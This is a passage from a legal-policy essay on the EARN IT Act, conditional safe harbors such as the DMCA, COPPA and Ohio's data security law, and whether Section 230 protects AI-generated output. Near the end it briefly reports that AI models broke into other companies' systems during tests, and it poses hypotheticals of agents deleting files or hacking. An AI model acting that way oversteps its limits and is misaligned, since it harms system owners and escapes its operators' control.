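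Section 6 protected a company whose officer had certified that it "has implemented, and is in compliance with" the practices, but the certification described in section 4 stated only that a thorough review had found no material non-compliance. A plaintiff could have argued that a certificate in the weaker wording earned no protection. Section 6 also required a certificate "in force" at the time of the events, but the bill neither defined that phrase nor provided a way to cancel a certificate that turned out to be false.

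### "Earning Immunity"

Section 6 of the bill, titled "Earning Immunity", would have stopped Section 230 from blocking federal civil suits by victims, state civil suits and state criminal charges if the underlying conduct amounted to one of the main federal CSAM crimes, such as distributing or possessing the material. Section 230 already allowed federal prosecutions. Companies would have kept their immunity for everything else users post, including defamation, and their (c)(2) protection for takedowns.

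The federal crimes require knowledge. For civil suits against online services, the bill lowered this to recklessness, which usually means consciously disregarding a serious risk. A victim might have won by proving that a company knew users were trading images like hers and deliberately avoided looking, without having to prove it knew hers were on its servers. State prosecutors would still have had to prove knowledge.

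A company could keep its immunity against all these cases by having a valid certificate, or by showing that it had "implemented reasonable measures" on the eleven matters, even if it had not adopted the commission's practices. In *The EARN IT Act Partially Repeals Section 230*, a post on his law blog, Eric Goldman described the bill as a repeal with a safe harbor that defendants could "earn" by either route.

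Suppose a woman sues a file-storage company because its users shared images of her abuse as a child, and she alleges that it ignored warnings about their accounts. If the company had certified, it could point to the Justice Department's public list, and a judge might dismiss the case early. If it relied on reasonable measures, her lawyers would want to see how it handled the warnings, and the case would probably go through discovery, as it would under the open standard that Citron and Wittes had proposed in 2017. If it had neither certified nor taken reasonable measures, it would lose its Section 230 defense, but she would still have to prove that it was at least reckless.

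The new liability would have begun one year after the practices became law or four years after the act became law, whichever came first. Even if every step had taken the longest time allowed, Congress would have voted on the practices about two years after passing the act, so the four-year date mattered only if the process broke down. If the commission never reached 14 votes, or Congress rejected its work, companies would have lost their immunity after four years unless they could show that they had taken reasonable measures. That gave the commission's industry members a reason to compromise, because blocking every proposal would have left their employers with only the vaguer reasonable-measures standard.

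### The fight over encryption

Encryption became the main public dispute over the March bill, even though the bill never mentioned it. The bill did list cryptography among the fields of expertise that could qualify a computer scientist for the commission.

Many services voluntarily scan the files their users store or share for CSAM. Scanning software that runs on a company's servers cannot find CSAM in end-to-end encrypted messages. Critics noticed that the practices had to cover "identifying" exploitation, and that the commission had to consider the effect on police investigations. If a practice required services to detect CSAM in private messages, a company that could not read those messages could not honestly certify that it complied.

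They also distrusted the people in charge. William Barr, then Attorney General, had often said the law should make encrypted services build a way in for police. In December 2019 Graham had pressed Facebook and Apple to find a solution themselves "or we're going to go do it for you", according to Sophos' *Kinda sorta weakened version of EARN IT Act creeps closer*. In June 2020 he and two other Republicans introduced a separate bill that openly banned end-to-end encryption, as Pfefferkorn (2020) explained in *There's Now an Even Worse Anti-Encryption Bill Than EARN IT*.

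Blumenthal replied that the EARN IT Act "is not about encryption and it never will be". The text partly supported him, since it required the commission to consider privacy and data security, and section 9 provided that nothing in the act required a service to "search, screen, or scan" for exploitation. But in an interview excerpted in Stanford CIS's *Is the EARN-IT Act a backdoor attempt to get encryption backdoors?*, Pfefferkorn called the voluntary label a "fiction" meant to avoid the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches.

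Supporters, including senators backing the 2022 version, argued that children's safety and encryption were compatible. The senators' "Myths and Facts" sheet described automated scanning as "not at odds with preserving online privacy". An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2022) called the claim "completely false". Much of this disagreement is about client-side scanning, in which software checks a file on the user's own phone before encrypting it. Supporters would stress that nobody can read the message in transit. But someone other than the sender and recipient can still learn what was in it, which is what people use end-to-end encryption to prevent. The Internet Society classed client-side scanning as a way of bypassing encryption entirely. It thought the 2022 bill would force encrypted services to adopt such scanning, build access for governments, or give up end-to-end encryption.

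The two sides also disagreed about how much good scanning would do. Graham spoke of "tens of millions of photos and videos" in circulation, and his supporters blamed indifferent companies. Pfefferkorn expected offenders to leave mainstream services for dark-web sites that already ignore the law, and everyone else to lose some security. TechFreedom (2023) warned that users' private messages would be open to thieves and hostile governments.

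The critics had the better argument about the March text. Nothing in the bill ruled out a best practice that banned encryption, although the bill itself did not ban it and six commissioners could have blocked such a practice. An encrypted service without a certificate would have had to convince a court that its measures for identifying abuse were reasonable even though it could not see the messages. The sponsors could have made Blumenthal's assurance reliable by writing it into the bill, and the committee tried to do so in July.

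### What changed in July 2020

On July 2 the committee unanimously approved Graham's rewrite of the bill and an encryption amendment by Senator Patrick Leahy. The rewrite kept the 19-member commission, the eleven topics and the 14-vote rule. It dropped the Attorney General's veto, the fast-track vote, the certification and the prison term. The Attorney General would only publish the practices. Companies would lose their immunity for the listed CSAM claims even if they followed the practices.

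| | March 2020 | July 2020 | 2022 and 2023 bills, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best practices | Congress votes on them; a company may certify | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Immunity from the listed CSAM claims | Kept through certification or reasonable measures | Removed | Removed |
| What a civil plaintiff must prove about the company's state of mind | Recklessness | Knowledge under federal law; under state law, whatever the state requires | Same as July 2020 |
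| Encryption | Not mentioned | No liability "because" a company uses it | Not an "independent basis for liability", but admissible as evidence |

Axios' *Graham to narrow tech liability bill* (2020) described the change as a softening. It did reduce the commission's powers, but it if anything increased companies' legal exposure. The March bill had tied state cases to the federal crimes, so one definition applied across the country. The July version allowed cases under any state law on the advertisement, promotion, presentation, distribution or solicitation of CSAM. In a state that punished negligence, a company could be liable without knowing about the material. R Street's *Coalition Letter on EARN IT Act* warned that services facing such a law would probably be unable to host anything their users post. The trade group NetChoice, quoted by Axios, complained that the sponsors were "kicking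 the issue to the states" so that the states would take the blame for weakening encryption.

Companies also had less reason to follow the commission's advice. Pfefferkorn asked why a company would spend money on the practices if it was liable either way, and remarked that there was nothing left to "earn". She gave a partial answer later in the same post. If the practices work, a company that follows them will have less CSAM on its service and therefore fewer lawsuits. In a state where negligence was the test, following them might also help the company show a jury that it was careful. But liability would create these incentives without a federal commission.

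Leahy's amendment gave encrypted services a defense against being held liable "because" they used end-to-end encryption, lacked the keys to decrypt a message, or declined to do something that would undermine their ability to offer such encryption. It was unclear when liability would count as being "because" of encryption. If a prosecutor charged a messaging company with ignoring complaints about an account, the company would say that it could not read the account's messages, and the prosecutor would say that the charge was about the complaints. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group that Pfefferkorn cites, predicted long litigation over this question. Pfefferkorn also doubted that the defense covered a company that refused to scan on users' phones.

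The amendment might also have led companies to search less for CSAM. Scanning gives a company knowledge that can make it liable, much as the court had feared in *Zeran*. A company that encrypts its users' files learns much less and also gets a defense. Pfefferkorn, who wants more encryption, welcomed this effect but pointed out that the sponsors might not have noticed it.

### Why the sponsors gave up the bargain

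Supporters and critics explained the change differently. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an advocacy group that had helped organize the 2019 hearing behind the bill, presented it as a punishment. The group's *The EARN IT Act Passed the Senate Judiciary Committee* (2020) said that technology companies had fought the bill so hard that senators "realized that Big Tech deserves a tougher response". It listed the loss of the safe harbor among the improvements and noted that separating the commission from Section 230 disposed of the industry's complaints about the commission.

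Pfefferkorn saw the rewrite as a response to legal objections. If the practices had no legal effect, it mattered much less that an unelected body wrote them or that Barr chaired it. The sponsors also seem to have thought that making the practices voluntary would solve the Fourth Amendment problem, since the rewrite dropped the disclaimer about scanning. Axios saw a political advantage in the new version's resemblance to the 2018 sex-trafficking exception, which had passed Congress easily.

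These explanations are compatible, because almost everyone who objected to the March bill objected to the conditional part of it. Victims' groups were happy to lose a safe harbor that would have protected companies from victims' lawsuits. The companies preferred the immunity they already had, and civil liberties groups feared what the commission would demand. Once the sponsors could get a unanimous vote without the bargain, they had little reason to defend it. The civil liberties groups still opposed the rewritten bill. ACLU (2020) acknowledged that the practices had become advisory but urged the committee to vote no.

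### The versions since

The 2020 bill reached the Senate calendar on July 20 and went no further, according to LegiScan's *EARN IT Act of 2020* (2020). A House version died in committee.

Graham and Blumenthal introduced another version in January 2022. It removed immunity for the same claims as the July 2020 version but weakened Leahy's protection for encryption. Under the text in Open Casebook's *EARN IT act*, using encryption could not be an "independent basis for liability", but a court could consider it as evidence. A plaintiff with another ground for her claim could therefore have argued that a company adopted encryption to avoid learning about abuse. In February, Blumenthal told the committee that the bill was meant to allow state civil suits on a standard lower than knowledge, according to ACLU (2023). The committee approved the bill unanimously, but it did not become law.

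The 2023 version kept the commission and the same approach to encryption. By then the sponsors no longer described immunity as something to earn. In their announcement, *Graham, Blumenthal Reintroduce EARN IT Act* (Senate Judiciary Committee), they promised to remove "blanket immunity" and called the practices voluntary. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate in May 2023, and the official record shows no later action (U.S. Congress, 2023).

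Lawfare's tracker, last updated in October 2025, lists no EARN IT bill in the following Congress. In December 2025, Graham, Blumenthal and eight other senators introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The Office of Senator Lindsey Graham (2025) argued that Congress had created the immunity for "then-fledgling" companies that are now among the most powerful in history. In less than six years, Graham had gone from proposing that companies earn part of their immunity, to proposing to remove that part, to proposing to end Section 230.

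The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the president signed in May 2025, requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent when the victim asks, but it does not make their Section 230 immunity depend on doing so. The closest thing in current CSAM legislation to the EARN IT Act's 2020 bargain is the much simpler 48-hour removal defense in the STOP CSAM Act. According to Lawfare's summary, smaller services would get two business days, and the defense would not apply to claims that a company promoted or facilitated trafficking or exploitation. Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin were still urging Congress to pass the bill in April 2026.

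## What happened where safe harbors already carry conditions?

The EARN IT Act never took effect, so nobody knows how its conditions would have worked. But several other laws already protect firms only if they meet certain conditions. The oldest dates from 1998, so courts and researchers have had time to see how firms respond.

| Scheme | What the firm must do | What it earns | Who judges compliance |
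|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright law, section 512 | Terminate repeat infringers and accommodate standard technical measures; hosts and search engines must also remove material on notice | No damages for users' infringement | A court, after a copyright owner sues |
| US children's privacy law (COPPA) | Join a private program approved by the FTC and follow its guidelines | Discipline by the program, in most cases, instead of FTC enforcement | The program, under FTC supervision |
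| Ohio's data security law | Keep a written security program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework | An affirmative defense to tort claims over a data breach | A court, after the breach |
| India's intermediary rules | Exercise "due diligence", which includes fast removal and labels on AI-made media | No liability for what users post | A court, though the government writes the rules |

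### Copyright notices and their errors

Section 230 has never covered copyright. For copyright claims, online services rely on section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Section 512 protects companies that carry internet traffic, store temporary copies, host users' files or link to other sites. A company that qualifies owes no damages for its users' infringement, though a court can still issue limited orders against it.

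Every company that wants this protection must have a policy of terminating "repeat infringers" and must accommodate "standard technical measures" for identifying or protecting copyrighted works. Hosts and search engines must also remove material promptly when a copyright owner sends a notice ("notice and takedown"), but they don't have to look for infringement themselves.

A host that receives a notice has an easy choice, because it keeps its protection if it removes the file and risks damages if it thinks the notice is wrong and leaves the file up. The user can object by sending a counter notice, but *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) reports that services called this procedure impractical and said few people used it.

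The same researchers tried to find out how many notices are valid. They and a team of law students read a random sample of the more than 108 million takedown requests that Lumen, a public archive, had received over six months, most of them about Google's web search. Nearly 30 percent of the sampled requests were of questionable validity. In one request in 25, the material the sender wanted removed did not match the work the sender claimed to own, which suggests about 4.5 million such mistakes in the full set. About one in 14 raised a question of fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission.

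*Takedown in two worlds* (Urban, Schofield and Karaganis, 2017), the peer-reviewed version, reports that 31 percent of the 1,827 requests in this sample had problems. In a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google Image Search, 70 percent raised questions. But one person had sent 53 percent of the image requests, and the researchers thought all of that person's requests were probably invalid. If so, about 36 percent of the remaining image requests raised questions, much closer to the figure for web search.

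These error rates are for requests rather than removals, and Google may have refused some of the bad requests. About half of the questionable web-search requests did not clearly identify the work or the infringing copy, but a badly written notice can still be about a pirated film. Over two-thirds of the web-search requests concerned torrent or file-search sites, where a mistake is less likely to remove anyone's lawful speech.

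*Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection*, a blog post from Nova Southeastern University, objected that the sample was mostly notices to Google, so it could not support claims about takedown requests in general. That is a fair criticism of the news coverage. The researchers' interviews also suggest that Google is unusual, since most of the services they spoke to received few notices and still had people review them. Google gave money for the study, but the researchers say it had no input into the methods or results.

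The services that received the most notices had automated how they handled them. Some also filtered uploads or let trusted copyright owners remove material directly, which the statute did not require. Smaller services feared that courts or legislators would come to expect these measures of everyone. These services could not afford the measures and worried about their users' freedom of expression. A similar problem could arise under Citron's proposal, because the practices of large companies would help define the duties of small ones.

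### How Cox lost its protection

Congress did not define "repeat infringer". The term could mean someone a court has found liable or someone a copyright owner has merely accused, as Copyright and Technology's *Copyright Office’s Section 512 Report Finds the Balance Askew* (2020) points out.

Cox Communications, an internet provider with about 4.5 million subscribers, tried to take advantage of this. The music publisher BMG sued Cox in 2014 because Cox's subscribers were sharing songs through BitTorrent, a system for transferring files directly between users' computers. Cox argued that it had to terminate only people whom a court had repeatedly found liable. The Fourth Circuit, which had also decided *Zeran*, rejected this reading in *BMG Rights Management (US) LLC v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2018). It held that a repeat infringer is anyone who infringes more than once, whether or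 not a court has found them liable. Only one other appeals court had expressly settled the definition, in 2016, so services had waited 18 years for an appeals court to explain one of the main conditions of their immunity.

Cox would have lost under either reading, because it did not follow its own policy. Under that policy, Cox ignored the first notice about a subscriber, sent warnings after the next six, then began restricting or suspending service, and considered termination only after the thirteenth. The count reset every six months.

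In practice, Cox employees had instructions to reconnect any customer they terminated. The manager in charge wrote that a termination fulfilled Cox's obligation under the safe harbor, after which it could "start over" and collect a few more weeks of payments. Cox stopped doing this in September 2012, and an internal email read "we now terminate, for real". Terminations then fell from an average of 15.5 a month to less than one. Of the 21 terminations in roughly the next two years, at least 17 involved customers who had also paid late or used too much bandwidth. Over the same period Cox issued more than 500,000 warnings and temporary suspensions. One manager chose not to terminate a customer who had already received a final warning, noting that the customer paid over $400 a month.

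Cox had also blocked all notices from BMG's agent, Rightscorp, because they contained offers to settle with the subscriber for $20 or $30. Cox deleted millions of them unread.

The court held that Cox had no safe harbor because it had to prove that it had "reasonably implemented" its policy and could not. But *A Mixed Result for Cox in the Fourth Circuit* (Bridy, 2018) emphasized that the judges did not criticize the policy's thirteen strikes, though copyright owners had argued for years that the limit should be three. The court left companies free to design their own policies as long as they carried them out.

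Grande, another internet provider, had an even worse record. It decided in 2010 not to enforce its policy and terminated no repeat infringers until June 2017, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2019). The judge found it hard to imagine a clearer case for denying the safe harbor.

The condition worked in both cases, in that firms with sham policies lost their protection. But BMG could prove that Cox's policy was a sham only because it had obtained years of internal email through discovery. If the statute had required only a written policy, or a certificate that a judge could check at the outset, Cox might have kept its immunity.

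### The standard that nobody adopted

The DMCA's other general condition, which concerns standard technical measures, has had no effect. To qualify, a technology must come out of "a broad consensus of copyright owners and service providers" in an open, voluntary process involving several industries. It must also be available to everyone on reasonable terms and not impose substantial costs on the services. In 1998 congressional committees urged the industries to start talks immediately.

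No tool had qualified by December 2022, when the U.S. Copyright Office (2022) reported to the Senate. A few commenters told the office that existing tools, such as digital fingerprinting of known works, already met the definition, but most disagreed.

They also disagreed about why no standard existed. Some copyright owners blamed the incentives. A service can lose its safe harbor if it doesn't accommodate a standard measure, so it is safer without a standard and can prevent one by staying out of the consensus. A company that has built a good filter may also prefer to keep it to itself or license it on its own terms. Technology companies said that the internet had become too varied for common standards and that voluntary tools worked better. Others blamed the statute's drafting, which leaves unclear how broad a consensus must be or how many industries must join it.

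The argument about incentives is the most convincing. The committees' model was DVD copy protection, but as the Copyright Office observed, film studios owned major patents for DVD players and could force manufacturers to negotiate. Online copyright owners had no similar leverage. Companies also developed effective filters during those years, so a lack of technology doesn't fully explain why no standard emerged.

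The office recommended clarifying that a consensus need not be unanimous and need only include the industries that a measure directly affects. Many copyright owners wanted the government to choose the measures, but the office declined to recommend that. The *SMART Copyright Act of 2022*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would have made that change but did not become law.

ITIF's safe harbor for Section 230 would also depend on industry agreement, so it could fail in the same way. But services outside it would have less immunity, which would give them a reason to agree on something. The four-year deadline in the March 2020 EARN IT Act was a similar incentive. Under the DMCA, by contrast, services keep their protection even while the parties fail to agree.

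### What the safe harbor is worth after *Cox v. Sony*

A firm that loses a safe harbor loses a defense, but the plaintiff still has to prove her case. This mattered when Sony and other record labels sued Cox over infringement that occurred in 2013 and 2014. The labels had sent Cox more than 163,000 notices in those two years. Cox had terminated 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026). Because of the earlier ruling, Cox could not use the safe harbor, and a jury awarded the labels $1 billion, or just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works.

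On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously decided that Cox was not liable for contributory infringement, which makes one party responsible for helping another to infringe. Lower courts had long held that a company could be liable if it knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, required intent, which a plaintiff can show only by proving that the company encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Continuing to serve customers who the company knows are infringing is not enough to prove intent.

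The labels argued that Congress would not have created a safe harbor for internet providers unless they faced liability without it. Thomas answered that the DMCA "merely creates new defenses". Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence", because internet providers would no longer face a realistic risk of liability even if they did nothing about infringement. Cox's lawyer had conceded at oral argument that the provision would not "do anything at all" after such a ruling, according to Nova Southeastern University's *Supreme Court Sends DMCA Safe Harbor to the Dustbin*. Less than two weeks after the decision, the Court set aside a ruling against Grande and told the lower court to reconsider it.

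Sotomayor's prediction is probably right for companies like Cox that only provide internet access, but it goes too far for hosts. Ochoa expects hosts to keep removing material when they receive notice because they still face other kinds of claim. A host may be liable for direct infringement, since the copies are on its own servers, or for vicarious infringement if it profits from infringement it could stop. Neither claim requires intent, and the safe harbor protects against both.

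Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Copyright Office, told senators in May 2026 that the ruling in *Cox v. Sony* had left "a bit of a hole in the law" (Donaldson, *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?*, 2026). She suggested that Congress could write contributory infringement into the statute, or let courts order internet providers to act against infringement without finding them at fault. Congress could also make some of the safe harbor's conditions mandatory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

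The Congressional Research Service also expects the ruling to make it harder to hold AI companies liable when users generate infringing material with their tools. AI developers would therefore have less reason to accept conditions in return for protection from such claims. More generally, firms can spend years complying with a demanding standard set by Congress, but they lose their reason to comply if a court narrows the liability that the safe harbor protects them from.

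### When the certifier fails

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) lets private organizations do much of the compliance checking. Websites and apps for children under 13 must notify parents and get their consent before collecting a child's personal information. An operator can join an FTC-approved private program, and in most cases the program's discipline then replaces formal FTC investigation and enforcement. Parents cannot sue under COPPA, so the safe harbor protects operators from a regulator, not from lawsuits by victims.

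A COPPA safe harbor program's guidelines must protect children at least as well as the FTC's rule does. The program must also review each member's practices every year, discipline members that break the guidelines and provide a way to resolve complaints, according to Mintz's *FTC Approves Another COPPA Safe Harbor Program* (2014).

The weak point of COPPA's safe harbor is that operators pay the programs that are supposed to police them. The FTC knew early on that enforcement might be a problem. When the kidSAFE program applied for approval, some commenters doubted that it could make its members comply, and it changed its plans before the FTC approved it (Winston & Strawn's *FTC Approves Sixth COPPA Safe Harbor Program*).

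In 2021 the FTC warned another program, Aristotle, that it might not be monitoring its members well enough. Aristotle's reply did not satisfy the agency's staff, who said they would recommend revoking its approval. Aristotle, one of seven approved programs, withdrew on June 1, and the FTC announced its removal that August. It was the first program to leave the list in two decades. Samuel Levine, then acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said there was "a clear conflict of interest" when companies fund the organizations that oversee them.

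One removal in twenty years could mean that the other programs worked, or that the FTC rarely checked. The announcement doesn't show which, because it describes Aristotle's poor monitoring and not what any member did to children's data. After the removal, every company that had paid Aristotle, careful or careless, could no longer get favorable treatment through its program, though it could apply to another. An AI firm whose immunity depended on a private certifier would face the same risk.

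In 2025 the FTC amended the COPPA rule to require safe harbor programs to publish lists of their members and report more to the agency. Parents and reporters can now see which companies each program certifies, which should make lax programs easier to spot, but those companies still pay the programs' fees.

### Borrowing a standard that already exists

Ohio avoided the DMCA's problem of unused standards by borrowing existing ones. Its 2018 Data Protection Act gives a business an affirmative defense against tort claims that its lack of reasonable security led to a data breach. The business must have created, maintained and complied with a written program that "reasonably conforms" to a recognized cybersecurity framework. Recognized frameworks include one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and the ISO 27000 series of international standards. When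 the publisher revises a framework, the business has a year to comply with the new version. Whether a program is adequate depends on the business's size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data.

Other states copied the idea but did not always offer as much protection. Utah passed a similar defense in 2021, and Iowa in 2023. Connecticut's 2021 law protects a complying business only from punitive damages, which courts add to punish serious misconduct. Texas did the same in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Some state AI laws now use NIST's framework for managing AI risks in a similar way.

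Evidence that these laws have improved security is hard to find. Ohio does not certify businesses or register those that rely on the defense, so there is no simple way to count them. The defense also matters only if a lawsuit reaches the question of whether the company's security was reasonable, and many breach cases end earlier, either in a settlement or because the plaintiffs cannot show that they suffered a legal injury. A company might adopt the NIST framework because of Ohio's law or because a customer or an insurer insists on it.

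The Ohio law would be of limited use in ending cases early. NIST's cybersecurity framework helps organizations manage risk and has no passing score, so the two sides' experts can disagree about whether a program conforms to it. An AI developer with a similar defense would know which document to follow, but it might still have to go through discovery to show that it had done so.

### India's rules for platforms and AI tools

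India makes immunity conditional for almost everything that users post. Section 79 of its Information Technology Act protects companies that store or transmit other people's information only if they observe due diligence. The government defines due diligence in rules that it can amend without passing a new act, and a company that breaks them loses its immunity. Under the 2021 rules, companies had to remove unlawful content within 36 hours of an order from a court or a government agency. The largest social media companies also had to appoint a compliance officer and two other officials living in India.

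In July 2021 the government told the Delhi High Court that Twitter had lost its protection because it had not made the three required appointments. Twitter made them, and in August the government told the court that the company had complied. The threat worked quickly, but appointments are much easier to check than the quality of a company's moderation.

In February 2026 India extended the conditions to synthetic media, which the rules define roughly as artificially made or altered audio, images and video that people are likely to take for real. The rules apply directly to AI companies. A service that offers tools for making synthetic media must use reasonable technical measures to stop users from producing certain unlawful material, including child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent and false documents. It must prominently label other synthetic media and, where technically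 feasible, embed permanent data showing its origin. Large social media companies must ask users whether a post is synthetic and take steps to verify the answer.

An earlier draft required the label to cover at least 10 percent of an image, but the final rules require only that it be prominent. A company could have tested its labels against the 10 percent rule with a few lines of code. The final wording gives designers more freedom but leaves the company less certain that it has complied.

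The same amendment cut the deadline for obeying a removal order from 36 hours to three, and for acting on a complaint about an intimate image from 24 hours to two. Speed matters greatly to the person in the image, and a moderator can often recognize the problem at a glance. A disputed political video is harder to judge, and three hours is barely enough time to ask a lawyer whether it is satire, let alone challenge the order. A company that delays risks losing its immunity. It is too early to know how much lawful material companies will remove to meet the new deadlines, but they have an incentive to obey every order, and many orders come from the same government that sets the conditions for immunity.

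### The carve-out that offered no safe harbor

Unlike a conditional safe harbor, FOSTA, the 2018 sex-trafficking exception to Section 230, removed immunity without letting careful companies earn it back. The law also created a federal crime of running a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, with heavier penalties if the operator recklessly contributes to sex trafficking.

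The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in June 2021 that the Justice Department had brought only one case under the new criminal provision as of that March. Prosecutors told the auditors they had succeeded with older laws, such as those on racketeering and money laundering. No court had awarded civil damages under the new provision. Meanwhile, the market had spread across more sites, some of which had moved overseas, where American investigators found it harder to get evidence.

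FOSTA was not the only reason advertisers moved. Federal authorities seized Backpage, then the largest site for commercial sex advertising, in April 2018, a few days before the president signed the law. They did not use FOSTA to do it, and the seizure alone would have sent advertisers elsewhere. The small number of prosecutions under FOSTA is better evidence against the new crime it created than the advertisers' move is, although a law can deter people without producing many cases.

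FOSTA and the DMCA both led services to remove lawful material, so a safe harbor does not prevent over-removal, but it may limit the removals to individual items. After FOSTA, Craigslist closed its whole personals section. Under the DMCA, a video site that receives a thousand notices can delete those thousand videos, some of them by mistake, and keep the rest of the site running. The two laws address very different harms, so the comparison is rough, but it supports the argument that conditions do less damage to lawful services than a carve-out does.

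### Writing better conditions

A vague condition can still catch obvious evasion. Cox could not have predicted from the words "appropriate circumstances" how many strikes it could allow, but it could easily have predicted that reconnecting everyone it terminated would look bad in court. If an AI company promised to suspend users who repeatedly seek help building weapons, then quietly reinstated those with expensive subscriptions, a court would see the problem without a precise definition of "reasonable". Vagueness hurts the company that tries to comply but cannot tell whether it has done enough. Congress could help that company by having an agency approve policies in advance, while still letting a plaintiff show that the company ignored its policy in practice.

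Where standards do not yet exist, the statute needs a default that AI developers dislike, so that they lose something by stalling. Congress could apply an existing framework until the industry agrees on something better, or let the immunity expire if no standard appears by a certain date.

To limit over-removal, a law has to penalize both wrongful complaints and wrongful deletions. Urban and colleagues recommended reforming the DMCA's penalties for misrepresentation and its rules on damages, and having services automatically reject obviously defective notices. A safe harbor for AI firms could let a company keep its protection when it refuses a complaint in good faith and records its reasons. Some victims would then wait longer for unlawful material to be removed, so the rule would suit defamation much better than child sexual abuse material.

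## Does Section 230 cover what an AI model generates?

Making Section 230 immunity conditional would put pressure on an AI company only where the company already has that immunity, and it probably doesn't have it for most of what a chatbot writes. The law is unsettled. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an August 2026 guide from the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls it an issue of first impression whether the defense extends to AI features that transform or summarize content.

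### Who supplied the unlawful part

Subsection (c)(1) covers only information "provided by another information content provider", so a service responsible even "in part" for creating or developing a post has no immunity for it. Almost anything a website does to a post could count as partly developing it, so courts needed a narrower test.

In its 2008 *Roommates.com* decision, the Ninth Circuit held that a service develops content, and loses its immunity, if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The site made people looking for rooms state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to filter the listings they saw. Two fair housing groups called this illegal discrimination. The court found that the compulsory questions contributed materially to the alleged illegality, but that a blank box for additional comments did not,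 even though some users filled it with discriminatory preferences.

Under this material contribution test, whether a computer produced the part that breaks the law matters more than whether it produced new words. Suppose a jury acquits a dentist of fraud, but a newspaper reports that it convicted her. A search engine that quotes the article has only repeated the newspaper's mistake, so she can sue the newspaper but not the search engine. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, cite a 2016 case in which the Sixth Circuit protected the snippets Google automatically shows under its links. They think an AI tool restricted to exact quotations would have a similar defense.

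Even an exact quotation can mislead. Henderson and colleagues describe a tool that, when asked what to do during a seizure, answered with the "Do Not Do This" part of a medical website. They think a court might deny immunity there, because the tool's selection reversed the meaning. The 2016 case is some evidence against this view, since Google won even though its snippet had run the plaintiff's name together with words from an unrelated child indecency case listed next to his.

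An AI tool might instead summarize the article about the dentist. If the summary repeats the newspaper's false report of a conviction, the company has a reasonable argument for immunity, because the falsehood came from the newspaper even though the model wrote every sentence. But if the newspaper correctly reported the acquittal and the summary changed it to a conviction, the company would probably have no immunity, because the model supplied the only defamatory part.

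To tell these situations apart, a judge has to compare the summary with the pages the tool retrieved, so the parties may need discovery just to find out where the false claim came from.

A model can also produce a false biography without retrieving anything. Henderson and colleagues report that an older version of ChatGPT said a court had found Lemley liable for misappropriating trade secrets. No court had. Lemley has written articles about trade secret law, which may be why the model linked him to misappropriation. A company can hardly argue that someone else provided a claim like this, unless the user typed it in.

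The same test determines whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's advice to a suicidal user. If the chatbot composes a message encouraging suicide, the company probably has no immunity, but if it copies a stranger's forum post word for word, the company might. In 2021 a 10-year-old asked Amazon's Alexa for a challenge, and it suggested touching a penny to a partly inserted plug, a stunt already circulating on social media. Amazon could have argued that the idea came from someone else. A company whose chatbot generated the idea could not, even though the danger to the child would have been the same.

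When an AI agent deletes a customer's files or breaks into a computer, a claim over the damage does not treat the company as a publisher, so Section 230 does not apply. Techdirt reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. The same article covered a Ninth Circuit ruling that, under the federal hacking law, a person, not the agent, does the "accessing", though it can be hard to say which person. If the agent instead posts a false review, the company again has to defend generated text.

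### The drafters, a justice and the other side

In the Supreme Court case *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the family of a woman killed in the 2015 Paris attacks argued that Google was liable because YouTube had recommended Islamic State videos. At oral argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked that AI "generates poetry, it generates polemics today". He said this went beyond picking, choosing, analyzing or digesting content, and so would not be protected by Section 230. He then asked the lawyers to assume he was right and returned to YouTube's recommendations. The Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230, so his remark has no legal force.

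Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote the law, agree with Gorsuch. Cox told the Washington Post in 2023 that Section 230 would be no defense if someone challenged the legality of content that ChatGPT had created, according to Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Courts give little weight to what legislators say about a law decades later, but the law's text supports their view. Eugene Volokh, a legal scholar who has written extensively on AI and libel, also thinks Section 230 doesn't protect generated content, according to the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026).

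The best contrary argument is that a model's output only rearranges information from others, much as Google's snippets do, because the model learns from other people's writing and responds to other people's prompts. The legal scholar Jess Miers has argued for protection since 2023. Reason reports that she is concerned about users who deliberately defeat a model's safeguards, and that Eric Goldman thinks the model and the user create the output together.

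A lawyer for one of the people suing Google answered the first part of this argument in the Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*. He wrote that if a false claim did not exist until a chatbot produced it, the chatbot cannot have remixed it from the training data. He added Volokh's point that people also speak by rearranging words they have heard.

Arguing that the model and the user created the output together may hurt the company, because it would then be responsible for the output "in part", and the statute protects a company only from claims over what somebody else provided. The company's case for immunity is stronger when the user supplies everything unlawful and the tool adds as little as a word processor would. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, seems to want courts to focus on users. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to generate child sexual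 abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, pointed out that xAI was itself being sued on the opposite theory.

### Why a safer model may have less protection

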